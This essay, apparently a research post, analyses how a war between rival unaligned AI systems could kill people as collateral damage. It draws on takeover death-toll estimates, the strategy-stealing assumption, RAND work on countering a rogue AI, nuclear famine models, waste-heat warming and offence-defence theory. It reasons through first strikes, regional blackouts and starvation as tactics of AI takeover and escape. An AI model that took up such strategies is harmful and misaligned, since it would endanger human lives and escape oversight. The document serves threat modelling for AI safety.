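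The practical plan he sketches in the discussion of his notes has the same limit. An AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved everyone inside, and then continue. He thinks the pause would probably last less than a month and almost certainly less than a year. Building more in space, so that the Earth itself survived, would probably delay the AI by less than a year. These delays are trivial for an AI without a rival, but in a race where capacity doubles every month, a year's delay would leave an AI with about 1/4,000 of its rival's capacity.

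Greenblatt also thinks that having many rogue AIs makes mass deaths more likely, because the AIs would be in different situations and only one of them has to benefit from something like a pandemic. If ten AIs each had an independent 10 per cent chance of benefiting, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one did. A commenter replied that the strength of the leading AI matters more than the number of AIs, since any AI that still had to worry about people would gain by killing them. The two points are compatible, because the leader's strength affects whether it needs to kill people, while the number of AIs affects how many chances there are for one to try.

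Other critics doubt that caring slightly about people would lead an AI to give up even a billionth of its resources. A billionth of the reachable universe may still be an entire galaxy, and an AI won't use a galaxy to support people if it prefers to use it for something else. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples, and may never buy an apple. Another commenter estimated that the matter needed to keep one person alive for a second could instead do as much computation as all of today's computers would in about three billion years.

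Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI gives up a small fraction of whatever it has. He observes that even people who mostly judge actions by their results wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy. In the payoff formula, the first kind of caring puts a fixed value on each life, so lives count for relatively less as the stake grows. The second kind gives them a weight that grows with the stake, so people would be safe whenever sparing them took a small enough share of it. Nobody knows which kind an advanced AI would have, if it had any.

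In an earlier comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover. He later cut this to about 20 per cent. After publishing the 2025 notes, he became more pessimistic and put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people at perhaps 35 per cent. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The figures are most useful for showing which assumptions matter, and whether AIs can coordinate matters a great deal.

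Unlike Christiano, Soares did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that they disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI pulls far enough ahead, the war ends before differences in growth can matter. The leader may also be like the 99 per cent defender above, for which the targeted attack is the best choice anyway.

That would make the war itself less deadly, but it would not save people from an indifferent winner, which has no reason to give up even a billionth of its resources for them. Soares argues in his post that such an AI would kill everyone, and he expects most of the deaths to come after the fighting. Christiano's worry applies to evenly matched AIs whose fight lasts long enough for growth to decide it. A defender strong enough to resist its rival, but not strong enough to win easily, has the most to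 lose by holding back. Unfortunately, people who hope that AIs will keep one another in check are also hoping for evenly matched AIs.

Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about intermediate death tolls, which he considers unlikely. He gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1 per cent of people, a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, and an 8 per cent chance of anything in between. If an AI takes over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent.

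He argues, in part, that societies limit the damage from a disaster until the systems that protect them fail, after which deaths rise steeply. In an epidemic, for example, hospitals keep most patients alive until there are too many to treat. He also compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

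Levin's point about failing systems applies well to collateral damage, because hospitals and power grids can collapse without anyone aiming at them. If he is right, the environmental strike in the example above would probably kill more than four billion people. His other main argument, that people would resist and the AI would exterminate them in response, fits a war between AIs less well. An AI busy fighting an equal might ignore scattered survivors who couldn't hurt it. The survival of a large minority of people therefore seems more likely in a war between AIs than in the takeovers Levin has in mind, though perhaps not by much.

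### A defender that has to keep people alive

People would prefer a defender that put a high weight on their lives, but such a defender might be more likely to lose. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) offers a hopeful view. It describes the assumption that any good strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future is also open to people with aligned AIs, meaning AIs that try to do what those people want. If this holds, people and their AIs who start with half of the world's computers, land and minerals should end up with about half of the influence over the future, and those who start with 99 per cent should end up with about 99 per cent.

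The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. In such games the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. The comparison is loose, because a struggle for the future has many players who all act at once. But the idea has some force when success depends mainly on gathering resources, because people's AIs could acquire money, energy and security for them, and people could decide later how to use them.

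The usual objection is that the two sides don't have the same options. An unaligned AI could start wars, spread pandemics, cause famines or, in principle, strip the oxygen from the air. All of this would hurt people and leave machines working, so the side that has to keep people alive couldn't retaliate in the same way. Suppose each side has 100 units of capacity, and the defender has to use 30 of its own on vaccines, food and shelter. It then has 70 units to fight the rival's 100, or about 41 per cent of the combined fighting capacity, before the rival attacks any of its machines.

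People would slow the defender down in other ways too. They obey laws and taboos that an unaligned AI can ignore, and they argue among themselves about what they want. They may also insist on approving important actions, or make their AIs safer by making them less capable. Waiting for approval would weaken the defender very little in a slow race but a good deal in a fast one. If it put the defender three days behind, the defender would have 49.9 per cent of the total capacity if capacity doubled every year, and 43 per cent if it doubled every week.

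In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful and well-meaning AGIs would fail to stop dangerous ones in many scenarios. His reasons include that attacking is easier than defending, that resources are short, and that people are reluctant to trust the good AGIs with the power they would need. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The remedies he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct.

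The strategy-stealing assumption fits two indifferent AIs better than it fits a caring AI and an indifferent one. Neither indifferent AI has to keep anyone alive, so each can copy the other's harshest methods. If they start out equal and both use those methods, each may well still have about a half share at the end, as in the race where neither pauses. People would then have died without either AI gaining anything.

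In the first version of the earlier example, a defender that had to spare people would use the targeted attack, win 90 per cent of the time and leave nearly everyone alive. An indifferent defender would win 97 per cent of the time and kill about half of humanity. The chance that the defender wins and a given person survives the fighting is about 90 per cent in the first case and about 48 per cent in the second.

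In the harder version, where the targeted attack wins only half the time, a person is still slightly more likely to survive the war with the caring defender (50 per cent) than with the indifferent one (45 per cent). If having to feed and protect people cut the caring defender's chance of winning below 45 per cent, the indifferent defender would give a person the better chance of surviving the war. But it would have no reason to keep the survivors alive after winning.

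## What could a fight between AI systems destroy?

An indifferent defender's choice of method matters to people because some methods could do enormous harm. That harm is easier to estimate for some methods than for others. Physicists understand well what it takes to heat a planet, and researchers have modelled famine after a nuclear war in detail. But nobody has a good estimate of how many people would die if several countries lost electricity and communications for months.

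### Infrastructure

AI systems run on electricity, computers and data links, so an AI fighting another would attack those, and people depend on them too. A rival that had copied itself widely might be running on machines in hospitals, banks and waterworks. To cut off its power or separate its copies from one another, a defender would have to break equipment that millions of people use.

The closest analysis, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines how the United States, rather than a defending AI, might stop an AI that had spread around the world and threatened people on a large scale. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers three options that one country could in principle carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent against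 the rogue AI.

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a pulse that causes voltage surges in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. Vermeer doubts that this would reliably disable an AI. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse (a windowless metal one does so about tenfold), and large data centres may be among the better shielded. Power grids are more exposed because their long cables pick up more of the energy. The pulse could therefore leave the AI's processors intact while cutting off electricity to everyone nearby. The pulse is at full strength only over a fairly small area, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war.

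Vermeer concludes that the pulse would make sense only if several unlikely conditions held at once. One is that it would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and keep fighting. A defending AI that was indifferent to people might accept a pulse that left a continent without electricity if its own machines were shielded and its rival's were not. It would have little reason to use the pulse if both sides had shielded machines and stored backups, since neither would gain much.

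An internet shutdown could also hurt people more than the AI. One method Vermeer considers is disrupting the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level are headquartered in the United States, and most look-ups would probably fail after about a day. But an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without the names, which exist for human convenience. Disrupting the routes that data takes between networks would require control of most of the world's largest network operators at once, many of them outside the United States. Vermeer thinks it is impossible to physically disconnect everything fast enough to be useful, because there are more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and many private and satellite links.

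A partial shutdown could still slow the AI's spread, but it would disrupt payments, traffic control, emergency services and the control systems of other infrastructure. It would not remove the AI from machines it already occupied, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet. A defending AI with copies around the world would also have trouble coordinating without the internet, which gives it a selfish reason to keep the network running. A defender concentrated in a few sites with private links would lose much less from a shutdown.

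Vermeer describes specialised AIs called "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the processing time that a rogue AI needed. Other programs on those machines would need that time too. He treats an off switch as desirable but optional, because the rogue AI might exploit it and because recovery might matter less than stopping the AI. An indifferent defender would have even less reason to include one, so the vermin could keep clogging computers after the war.

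The other kind, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue on infected machines and remove it. This is close to the neutralising machine LeCun proposed, but Vermeer is much less confident than LeCun that it would win. The limits that keep it under human control might make it too weak to beat an opponent without them. But it could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue might have to break into one device after another. Vermeer considers specialised AI the most promising of the three options and the least destructive to infrastructure, though still highly speculative.

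Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, with specialised AI first, then an internet shutdown, and the pulse only as a last resort. A defending AI that followed the same order would do more damage each time a milder method failed, so people would be safest if the rival gave way early. They would also be safer if the defender knew where its rival was, because much of the collateral damage would come from having to attack everywhere the rival might be. Vermeer notes that when specific targets are known, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a pulse.

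He gives no estimate of deaths, and the number would depend heavily on how long the damage lasted. Two attacks that cut off power to the same number of people could differ a hundredfold in how many they killed. Most cities can survive a three-day blackout, but after three months a city might have no running water, no refrigerated medicine and little food in its shops. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, so damage to equipment is much more dangerous than a shutdown that engineers can reverse.

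Past cyberattacks are a poor guide to the worst case. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) finds that publicly known operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, but argues that AI could change this, chiefly by easing the shortage of human experts. Unreliable AI would still limit attackers, but *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI in cyber operations, argues that it favours them over defenders because failures hurt them less, especially if they tolerate collateral damage. An AI indifferent to harming humans would be such an attacker.

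### Not knowing who attacked

People could make the damage worse by responding to the wrong attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. About fifty players, roughly a third of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, acted as senior national security officials advising the president on a cyberattack. The attack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

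In the first part, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, which would call for a forceful response and preparations to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were to blame, and quick cooperation with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess could have been disastrous. Fear of further attacks also made players favour more aggressive action.

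Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Once the players knew they faced a rogue AI, they wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some wanted to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

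Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find out what officials would need to know, so it can't show which responses would work. It also included only one hostile AI group. Attribution would be even harder if two AI systems were fighting, because the defender might be the one cutting the power lines. A government that saw only the blackout might attack the defender and help its rival win, or it might blame another country. Either AI could also benefit from disguising its attack as someone else's. Such mistakes could turn a fight between AI systems into a war between nuclear-armed states.

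### Populations

Such a war could kill far more people than the cyberattack that set it off. When cities burn after nuclear explosions, soot rises high into the atmosphere, spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. Climate, crop and fishery models give these estimates for three possible wars:

| War | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of year two | Fall in calories from crops |
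|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million | 7% |
| India–Pakistan, 500 weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | up to 50% |
| US and allies–Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | about 90% |

The third column gives the number of people who would starve if everyone else received just enough food to live, based on the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. In each case, famine threatens at least nine times as many people as the explosions kill, and most of those at risk of starving live far from the fighting. The four billion deaths from the invented strike in the earlier example are within the range of these estimates.

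The estimates depend heavily on what people do after the war. They assume that countries stop trading food and that half of the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people instead. If countries shared all their food equally, wasted none and gave people all the crops now fed to livestock, the 2.5 billion people at risk after the larger India–Pakistan war could in principle all survive. Even with these measures, there would not be enough food for everyone after the largest war.

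A war between AI systems could make it very difficult to share food, which takes ports, fuel, payments and communications. The models include a halt in international trade but not shortages of fuel and fertiliser or damage to infrastructure. If AI systems had already wrecked the power grids, the famine could be worse than modelled. The models also leave out adaptations that could save lives, including greenhouses, hardier crops, and foods that grow with little light. All the figures depend on how much soot the burning cities produce, which varies with the weapons and targets.

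An AI fight could lead to nuclear war in several ways. One AI might use electromagnetic pulses that a government mistook for a first strike, or interfere with the systems that warn of an attack. It might also provoke a war so that the two sides' missiles would destroy its rival's data centres, or so that soot would block out sunlight. At its worst, the soot from the largest nuclear war would cut the sunlight reaching cropland by roughly 70 per cent, which would cripple a rival that ran on solar panels but hardly affect an AI with nuclear reactors. None of these plans would need people to starve, but starvation would be very hard to prevent if the plan relied on darkness.

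The death of five billion people would not make humanity extinct. In a 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined whether an AI could kill everyone by nuclear war, disease or changing the climate. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer's summary in Scientific American, reports their conclusion that even an AI that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. The explosions could not make all farmland radioactive or put as much ash into the air as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

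They were more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

Disease can't hurt machines, so it is an unlikely weapon between AI systems that no longer need people. It becomes more likely if one side relies on human workers or soldiers. An AI that released a pathogen to kill the staff of its rival's power stations would be killing them deliberately, but it would have no reason to choose a disease that stopped spreading once they were dead. Everyone else who caught the disease would be collateral damage, and they could outnumber the staff by thousands to one.

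The study also examined deliberate changes to the climate. The team thought people could survive ordinary warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But industry can make much stronger greenhouse gases that last for centuries, and releasing a smaller amount of them than the world's yearly output of plastic could make the Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer writes that none of these extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". An AI would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating after society collapsed. An AI fighting a war might well control those weapons or factories and be able to outlast society. But an indifferent AI would not be aiming for extinction, so if the study is right, collateral damage from nuclear war or disease could kill most people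 but would probably not kill everyone. Even so, a typical person would have only about a one in five chance of escaping starvation in the largest nuclear war.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control would not have to hurry and could take billions of years to kill everyone. This is a good objection if the AI wants everyone dead. A winning AI that is indifferent to humans would not hunt down survivors, but its industrial expansion could still kill them. Vermeer's team did not study that threat.

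### The biosphere

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, or only 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Two AI systems racing to build the most factories and data centres could raise that figure enough to warm the planet, even if they burned no fossil fuel.

The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Directly above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts reach each square metre that faces the Sun, which averages to 340 watts over the whole globe, day and night. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of this and absorbs roughly 240 watts per square metre across its 510 million square kilometres. One per cent of the absorbed total is about 1,220 terawatts, or 2.4 watts per square metre, which is 61 times what people use now. Six doublings of human energy use would slightly exceed that, since they multiply it by 64.

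Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by around 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Waste heat equal to one per cent of absorbed sunlight would heat the Earth about 60 per cent as strongly. If the climate responds in the same way, it would add about 1.8°C to the warming that has already happened. If waste heat then doubled once more, its effect would exceed that of doubled carbon dioxide.

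| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Watts per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 20 | 0.04 | 0.03°C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | about 2°C |
| 7 | 2,560 | 5 | about 4°C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | about 8°C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 40 | too large for this method |

If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, six doublings would take about two centuries. If it doubled every month, as in the second-fastest of the earlier examples, they would take six months and the next two doublings only two more, so the heating would go from noticeable to catastrophic very quickly. After ten doublings, waste heat would equal a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which is too much for estimates based on small changes to apply.

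The physics is the most reliable part of this calculation, but nobody knows whether AI-run industry could double its energy use every month, or keep doing so until it used 64 times as much energy as people do now. Mines, power plants and cooling equipment would have to grow with it. More efficient machines could let an AI increase its computing power with little extra energy. A short war would probably end long before the sixth doubling, unless the AI systems had been racing for some time before they fought.

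The damage depends heavily on the energy source. The calculation fits nuclear fission or fusion, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than the surface they cover. But at about 50 watts of electricity per square metre, 1,280 terawatts would require around 26 million square kilometres of panels, a sixth of the world's land and more than all its cropland. Supplying that much energy from fossil fuels would release, within about a year, nearly as much carbon dioxide as the air now holds, which would be a bigger problem than the waste heat.

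Some places would become too hot much sooner than the planet as a whole. If AI systems used 1,280 terawatts on one per cent of the world's land, an area about the size of Mongolia, they would release around 850 watts of heat per square metre. That is more than three times the sunlight an average square metre of the Earth absorbs. Winds would carry much of the heat away, but the region and its surroundings would still become far hotter.

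As with a pause in building, one AI could do little about the heat alone. If two equal rivals each used 640 terawatts and one switched everything off, the total would fall by half, but the other AI, doubling its power use every month, would bring it back to 1,280 terawatts within a month.

The oceans heat up slowly, which would delay the worst of the warming. At six doublings, the Earth's surface would warm by only about 0.3°C in the first year. Waste heat stops when the machines do, and the extra warmth then escapes into space over years or decades. Much of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, by comparison, would stay in the air for centuries. If an industrial race ended within a year and the winner shut down most of its machines, many people might survive, but an indifferent winner that still had a use for the machines would keep them running.

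## When does a successful defence also protect people?

Whether a war between AI systems lasts long enough to heat the planet or starve a continent depends partly on how hard it is to attack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, gives the usual view that harms become less likely and less severe as the balance shifts from offence towards defence. This rule is reasonable when the defence is meant to protect people. But an AI that is indifferent to people defends itself, and they benefit only from the parts of its defence that happen to cover them.

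### Striking first

When attack is easy, each side may have a first-strike incentive, meaning that it gains by attacking before the other does. Easy attack doesn't always create this incentive, so *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats the two separately. Nobody can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack, for example, but a country gains little by launching first if its enemy's submarines will survive and fire back.

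According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, moving first gives an attacker an advantage if the attacker can achieve surprise, the surprise shifts the ratio of forces, and offence is strong enough to turn that shift into further gains. AI systems could meet all these conditions. A cyberattack needs no visible troop movements, can take effect in seconds, and may disable the processors the victim would have used to respond. According to the same notes, if A gains by moving first, so does B, because moving first denies A the chance.

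In the earlier case, two equal AIs can split a prize of 100 evenly or lose 10 each by fighting over it. Suppose that whichever AI strikes first wins 55 per cent of the time. Striking first is then worth 45, and being struck first is worth 35. If each AI trusted the other to wait, neither would attack, because an even split is worth 50. But if an AI thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival is about to attack, it does better to attack at once. If the first striker wins 58 per cent of the time, the threshold drops to one in nine. Above 60 per cent, each AI does better to attack even if it is sure that its rival is peaceful.

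A first strike also has to stop the rival from hitting back, which favours methods that cover a wide area. Suppose the rival runs at 20 sites, and each attack on a site independently has a 95 per cent chance of success. The chance that all 20 succeed is only 36 per cent. Blacking out the whole region might do better, and it would also cut power to sites that the attacker didn't know about. A more careful attacker could find out which hospitals share a power line with its targets, but this would take time, and probing the network might reveal the attack.

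### Short wars and long ones

Easy attack has one advantage for bystanders: the war may end quickly. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* treats a war as a series of operations, each of which may settle it or end in stalemate. If each operation has a 50 per cent chance of settling the war, the average war takes two operations, but at 5 per cent it takes twenty. For a city without electricity, that could mean a blackout of months instead of days. But a short war is better for people only if the damage stops when the fighting does, which isn't true of nuclear famine or a spreading pathogen.

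In the model, the fighters do worst when attack is moderately effective, so that it works often enough to be tempting but seldom settles the war. Both sides arm most heavily when an attacker and a defender with equal forces have equal odds, because an extra weapon then affects the result most. For two AIs, arming would mean building power stations, mines and chip factories. People could lose land and electricity to this build-up even if the AIs never fought.

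Strong protection around the machines can also push the fighting elsewhere. An AI that can't break into its rival's bunkers can still attack the fuel, transformers and spare parts that keep them running, along with the people who deliver and install them. The study *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* gives two main reasons why states target civilians in war. They intend to annex enemy territory, or they are desperate to win a long war of attrition and to save lives on their own side. The desperation to win could affect an indifferent AI too, if its precise methods kept failing.

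Governments have often expected a quick victory and ended up in a war of attrition. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives several examples, including Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia in 1914, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. AIs that had never fought one another could make the same mistake. People would then suffer both a sudden, indiscriminate attack and the months of war that followed.

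### What happens when both sides grow

The balance between attack and defence can change even if the weapons stay the same. In the two cases Garfinkel and Dafoe model in most detail, increased investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One case is a ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, at most 1,000 soldiers from each side can fight effectively at each one, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the attacker sends them all to one crossing, where they meet 100 defenders, and 800 get through. With 3,000 on each side, the attacker can send 1,000 to each of three crossings and get 1,200 through in total. With 5,000 on each side, there are 500 defenders at every crossing, and no attackers get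 through.

The other case is the search for software flaws. A flaw is most useful to an attacker if the defender hasn't found it, since the defender would otherwise repair it. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. If there are 100 flaws and each side can find 10, the attacker has 9 usable ones. Now suppose both sides' ability to find flaws doubles every month. The attacker has 16 usable flaws after one month, 24 after two and 16 again after three. After four months it has none, because the defender can find them all.

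This simple version assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which is unrealistic for software that changes every week. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both used similar AI tools and tended to find the same flaws, the defender would be better off throughout. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. They think automated searching would decisively favour defence in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

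Missile attacks seem to follow a different pattern, in which damage keeps growing as attacker and defender both add weapons. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at every incoming missile, and interceptors work 80 per cent of the time. Two missiles out of ten get through, and so do 200 out of 1,000. A defender could in theory fill the sky with interceptors, but they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might eventually manage it, because drones can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn.

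The result for software is encouraging for AI systems that improve very quickly, but finding a flaw doesn't repair it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on advanced AI and national security, points out that critical infrastructure can run for years or decades on software with known flaws. Some systems can't stop for repairs, some depend on old programs, and some of the companies that wrote the software no longer exist. An AI could therefore secure its own software while the local waterworks was still at the stage where attackers gain most.

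### Does the balance ever change much?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will upset the balance between offence and defence, because earlier technologies rarely did. He observes that war deaths per person have varied widely since 1400 but show almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes. Computing has also become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s without cyberattacks becoming overwhelming. He suggests this may be because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes and a hacker has to protect its own computers, so a technology that helps attackers in general may not give any of them a lasting advantage.

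*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, questions whether war deaths measure the balance between offence and defence. Defence was strong in the First World War, yet the war was one of the deadliest on record, partly because neither side could finish it. The reply proposes looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, far more than any four political groups could have held 100,000 years ago, which suggests conquest has often worked.

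It also argues that a temporary advantage may be enough. A conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later has trouble defending the land. An AI that expected its advantage to fade would have more reason to attack while it lasted, as with the first-strike incentive.

The reply adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. No recorded conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people worldwide in a year, but several per century have done so since. One reader's alternative explanation is that recent wars have involved more of the world at once. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5 per cent of the population, but it hardly affected the global figure. This is a fair criticism of the chart, but a war between AIs with copies on every continent could also involve much of the world at once.

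The most important objection for bystanders is that human victors have nearly always wanted a habitable world afterwards. A commenter on the reply argues that wars between humans therefore teach us little, and suggests looking at how people have treated rainforests, buffalo and rats. The reply gives the example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would have to build sealed habitats at enormous expense, and most would probably die anyway, while an AI that no longer needed human workers might be barely affected.

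Tabarrok's explanation works better for the balance between two AIs. Both have processors and power supplies to protect, so an AI that invents a weapon against machines will eventually need a defence against the same weapon. It has no such reason to develop a defence against poisoned air. Competition between AIs could therefore keep the balance between them stable for a long time while people became steadily easier to kill.

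### Protecting machines and protecting people

Unlike a person, an AI can keep copies of itself in many places, so it can survive an attack that kills many people. Suppose a defender keeps a complete copy in each of ten cities. Its rival fires one missile at each city, and the defender's interceptors have an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile. On average, two cities are destroyed, and the chance that all ten escape is about 11 per cent. The defender is wiped out only if all ten missiles get through, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. With 100 cities, 100 copies and 100 missiles, the defender would be even safer, but an average of 20 cities would be destroyed.

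The same interceptors are thus a nearly perfect defence for the AI and a poor one for the people in the cities. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that a balance between offence and defence exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Destroying an AI's hardware and copies is one objective, and killing people is another, so the balance can favour defence in one case and attack in the other. How much people benefit from the AI's protection depends on the threat:

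| Threat | What the AI needs | What people need | Is protection shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Secure software on its own machines and links | Secure software in hospitals, banks, waterworks and power stations | Often, if both use the same programs and the AI publishes its repairs |
| Pathogens | Nothing, unless it relies on human workers | Early detection, vaccines, clean air and isolation | Hardly at all |
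| Electricity and networks | Power and data links for its own sites | Power for water, food, heating and medicine over whole regions | Yes, while the AI depends on public systems |
| Blast and electromagnetic pulse | Buried or shielded machines, with copies elsewhere | Shelter from blast, then food, water and working infrastructure | Only if the defence stops weapons before they go off |
| Climate | Cooling, and power that doesn't depend on the weather | Tolerable heat, breathable air and harvests | Partly, since machines can work in conditions that kill people |

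An AI's defence is most likely to protect people too when it repairs software flaws, because data centres and hospitals use many of the same programs. If the defender finds a flaw in a common program and publishes the repair, everyone can install it. But if the rival uses the program too, the defender may prefer to keep the flaw secret, repair its own copies and attack through everyone else's. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that finding ways to push the balance further towards defence is more useful than asking which side it favours. This is good advice for a government that wants to protect the public, but an AI could follow it on its own machines without making anyone else safer.

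Of an AI's defences, the one against pathogens would protect people least. *Superintelligence Strategy* finds that attackers have significant advantages in biology, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study that reaches a similar conclusion and suggests that AI may worsen the imbalance. An AI that is indifferent to people and has no human workers has no reason to correct this imbalance. One that relied on a few thousand technicians might protect them in sealed buildings but leave their relatives exposed.

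Shared protection can also fade with time. An AI that buys its electricity from the public grid has a selfish reason to defend the grid. Once it has its own reactors and private cables, it can let the grid fail. Its defence no longer has to cover the equipment people use, so they are less protected even though the AI is better protected. The AI could also come to tolerate a more damaged climate. Heat makes machines harder to cool, so even an AI indifferent to people would rather avoid some warming, but it could adapt its cooling systems to temperatures that no crop would survive.

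*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to rate the balance between offence and defence in different domains. They consider a world with many powerful AIs, some of which follow human intentions and defend people against the others. They rate biology as strongly favouring offence and cybersecurity as moderately favouring it. For physical defence, which includes power grids and data centres, they say the balance depends on the context. They are unsure about large-scale propaganda but suspect it favours offence.

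The paper describes these ratings as speculative and gives no measurements to support them. Even so, they suggest a problem for people who rely on an AI defender that is indifferent to them, because the domain that most favours attack is also the one where the defender has least to protect. Some of the countermeasures the paper mentions, such as self-spreading vaccines, would take a great deal of work that benefits only people.

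otto.barten and Martin also propose what they call the single domain theorem. If an attacker can win in one domain and that is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails, however strong it is elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to human survival, but people are exposed in more domains than machines are. Suppose a rival has reasons to attack once through each of the five threats in the table, and a defence stops each attack 90 per cent of the time. People avoid all five disasters 59 per cent of the time. If the defender ignores pathogens and people can stop only 20 per cent of those attacks on their own, the figure drops to 13 per cent. The defender's chance of escaping the other four is 66 per cent either way.

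A commenter, Seth Herd, thinks these defences could work against AIs at roughly human level but would delay superintelligent ones by only months or years. If he is right, the table is most useful for the early period, when AIs would also depend most on infrastructure they share with people.

### When one party's protection helps its neighbours

Economists have studied a similar question with car theft. Lojack is a small radio tracker hidden in a car, and it stays silent until the owner reports a theft. It doesn't make that car less likely to be stolen, because thieves can't see it. But thieves who know that some cars have trackers run a risk with every car they take.

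Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in American city centres where the Lojack car tracker was available, and more modestly in the rest of those states. NBER's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, gives falls of 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles. In high-crime areas, an additional tracker was worth up to 15 times as much to society as it cost. Buyers received less than a tenth of the benefit, so they bought far fewer trackers than would have been best for society.

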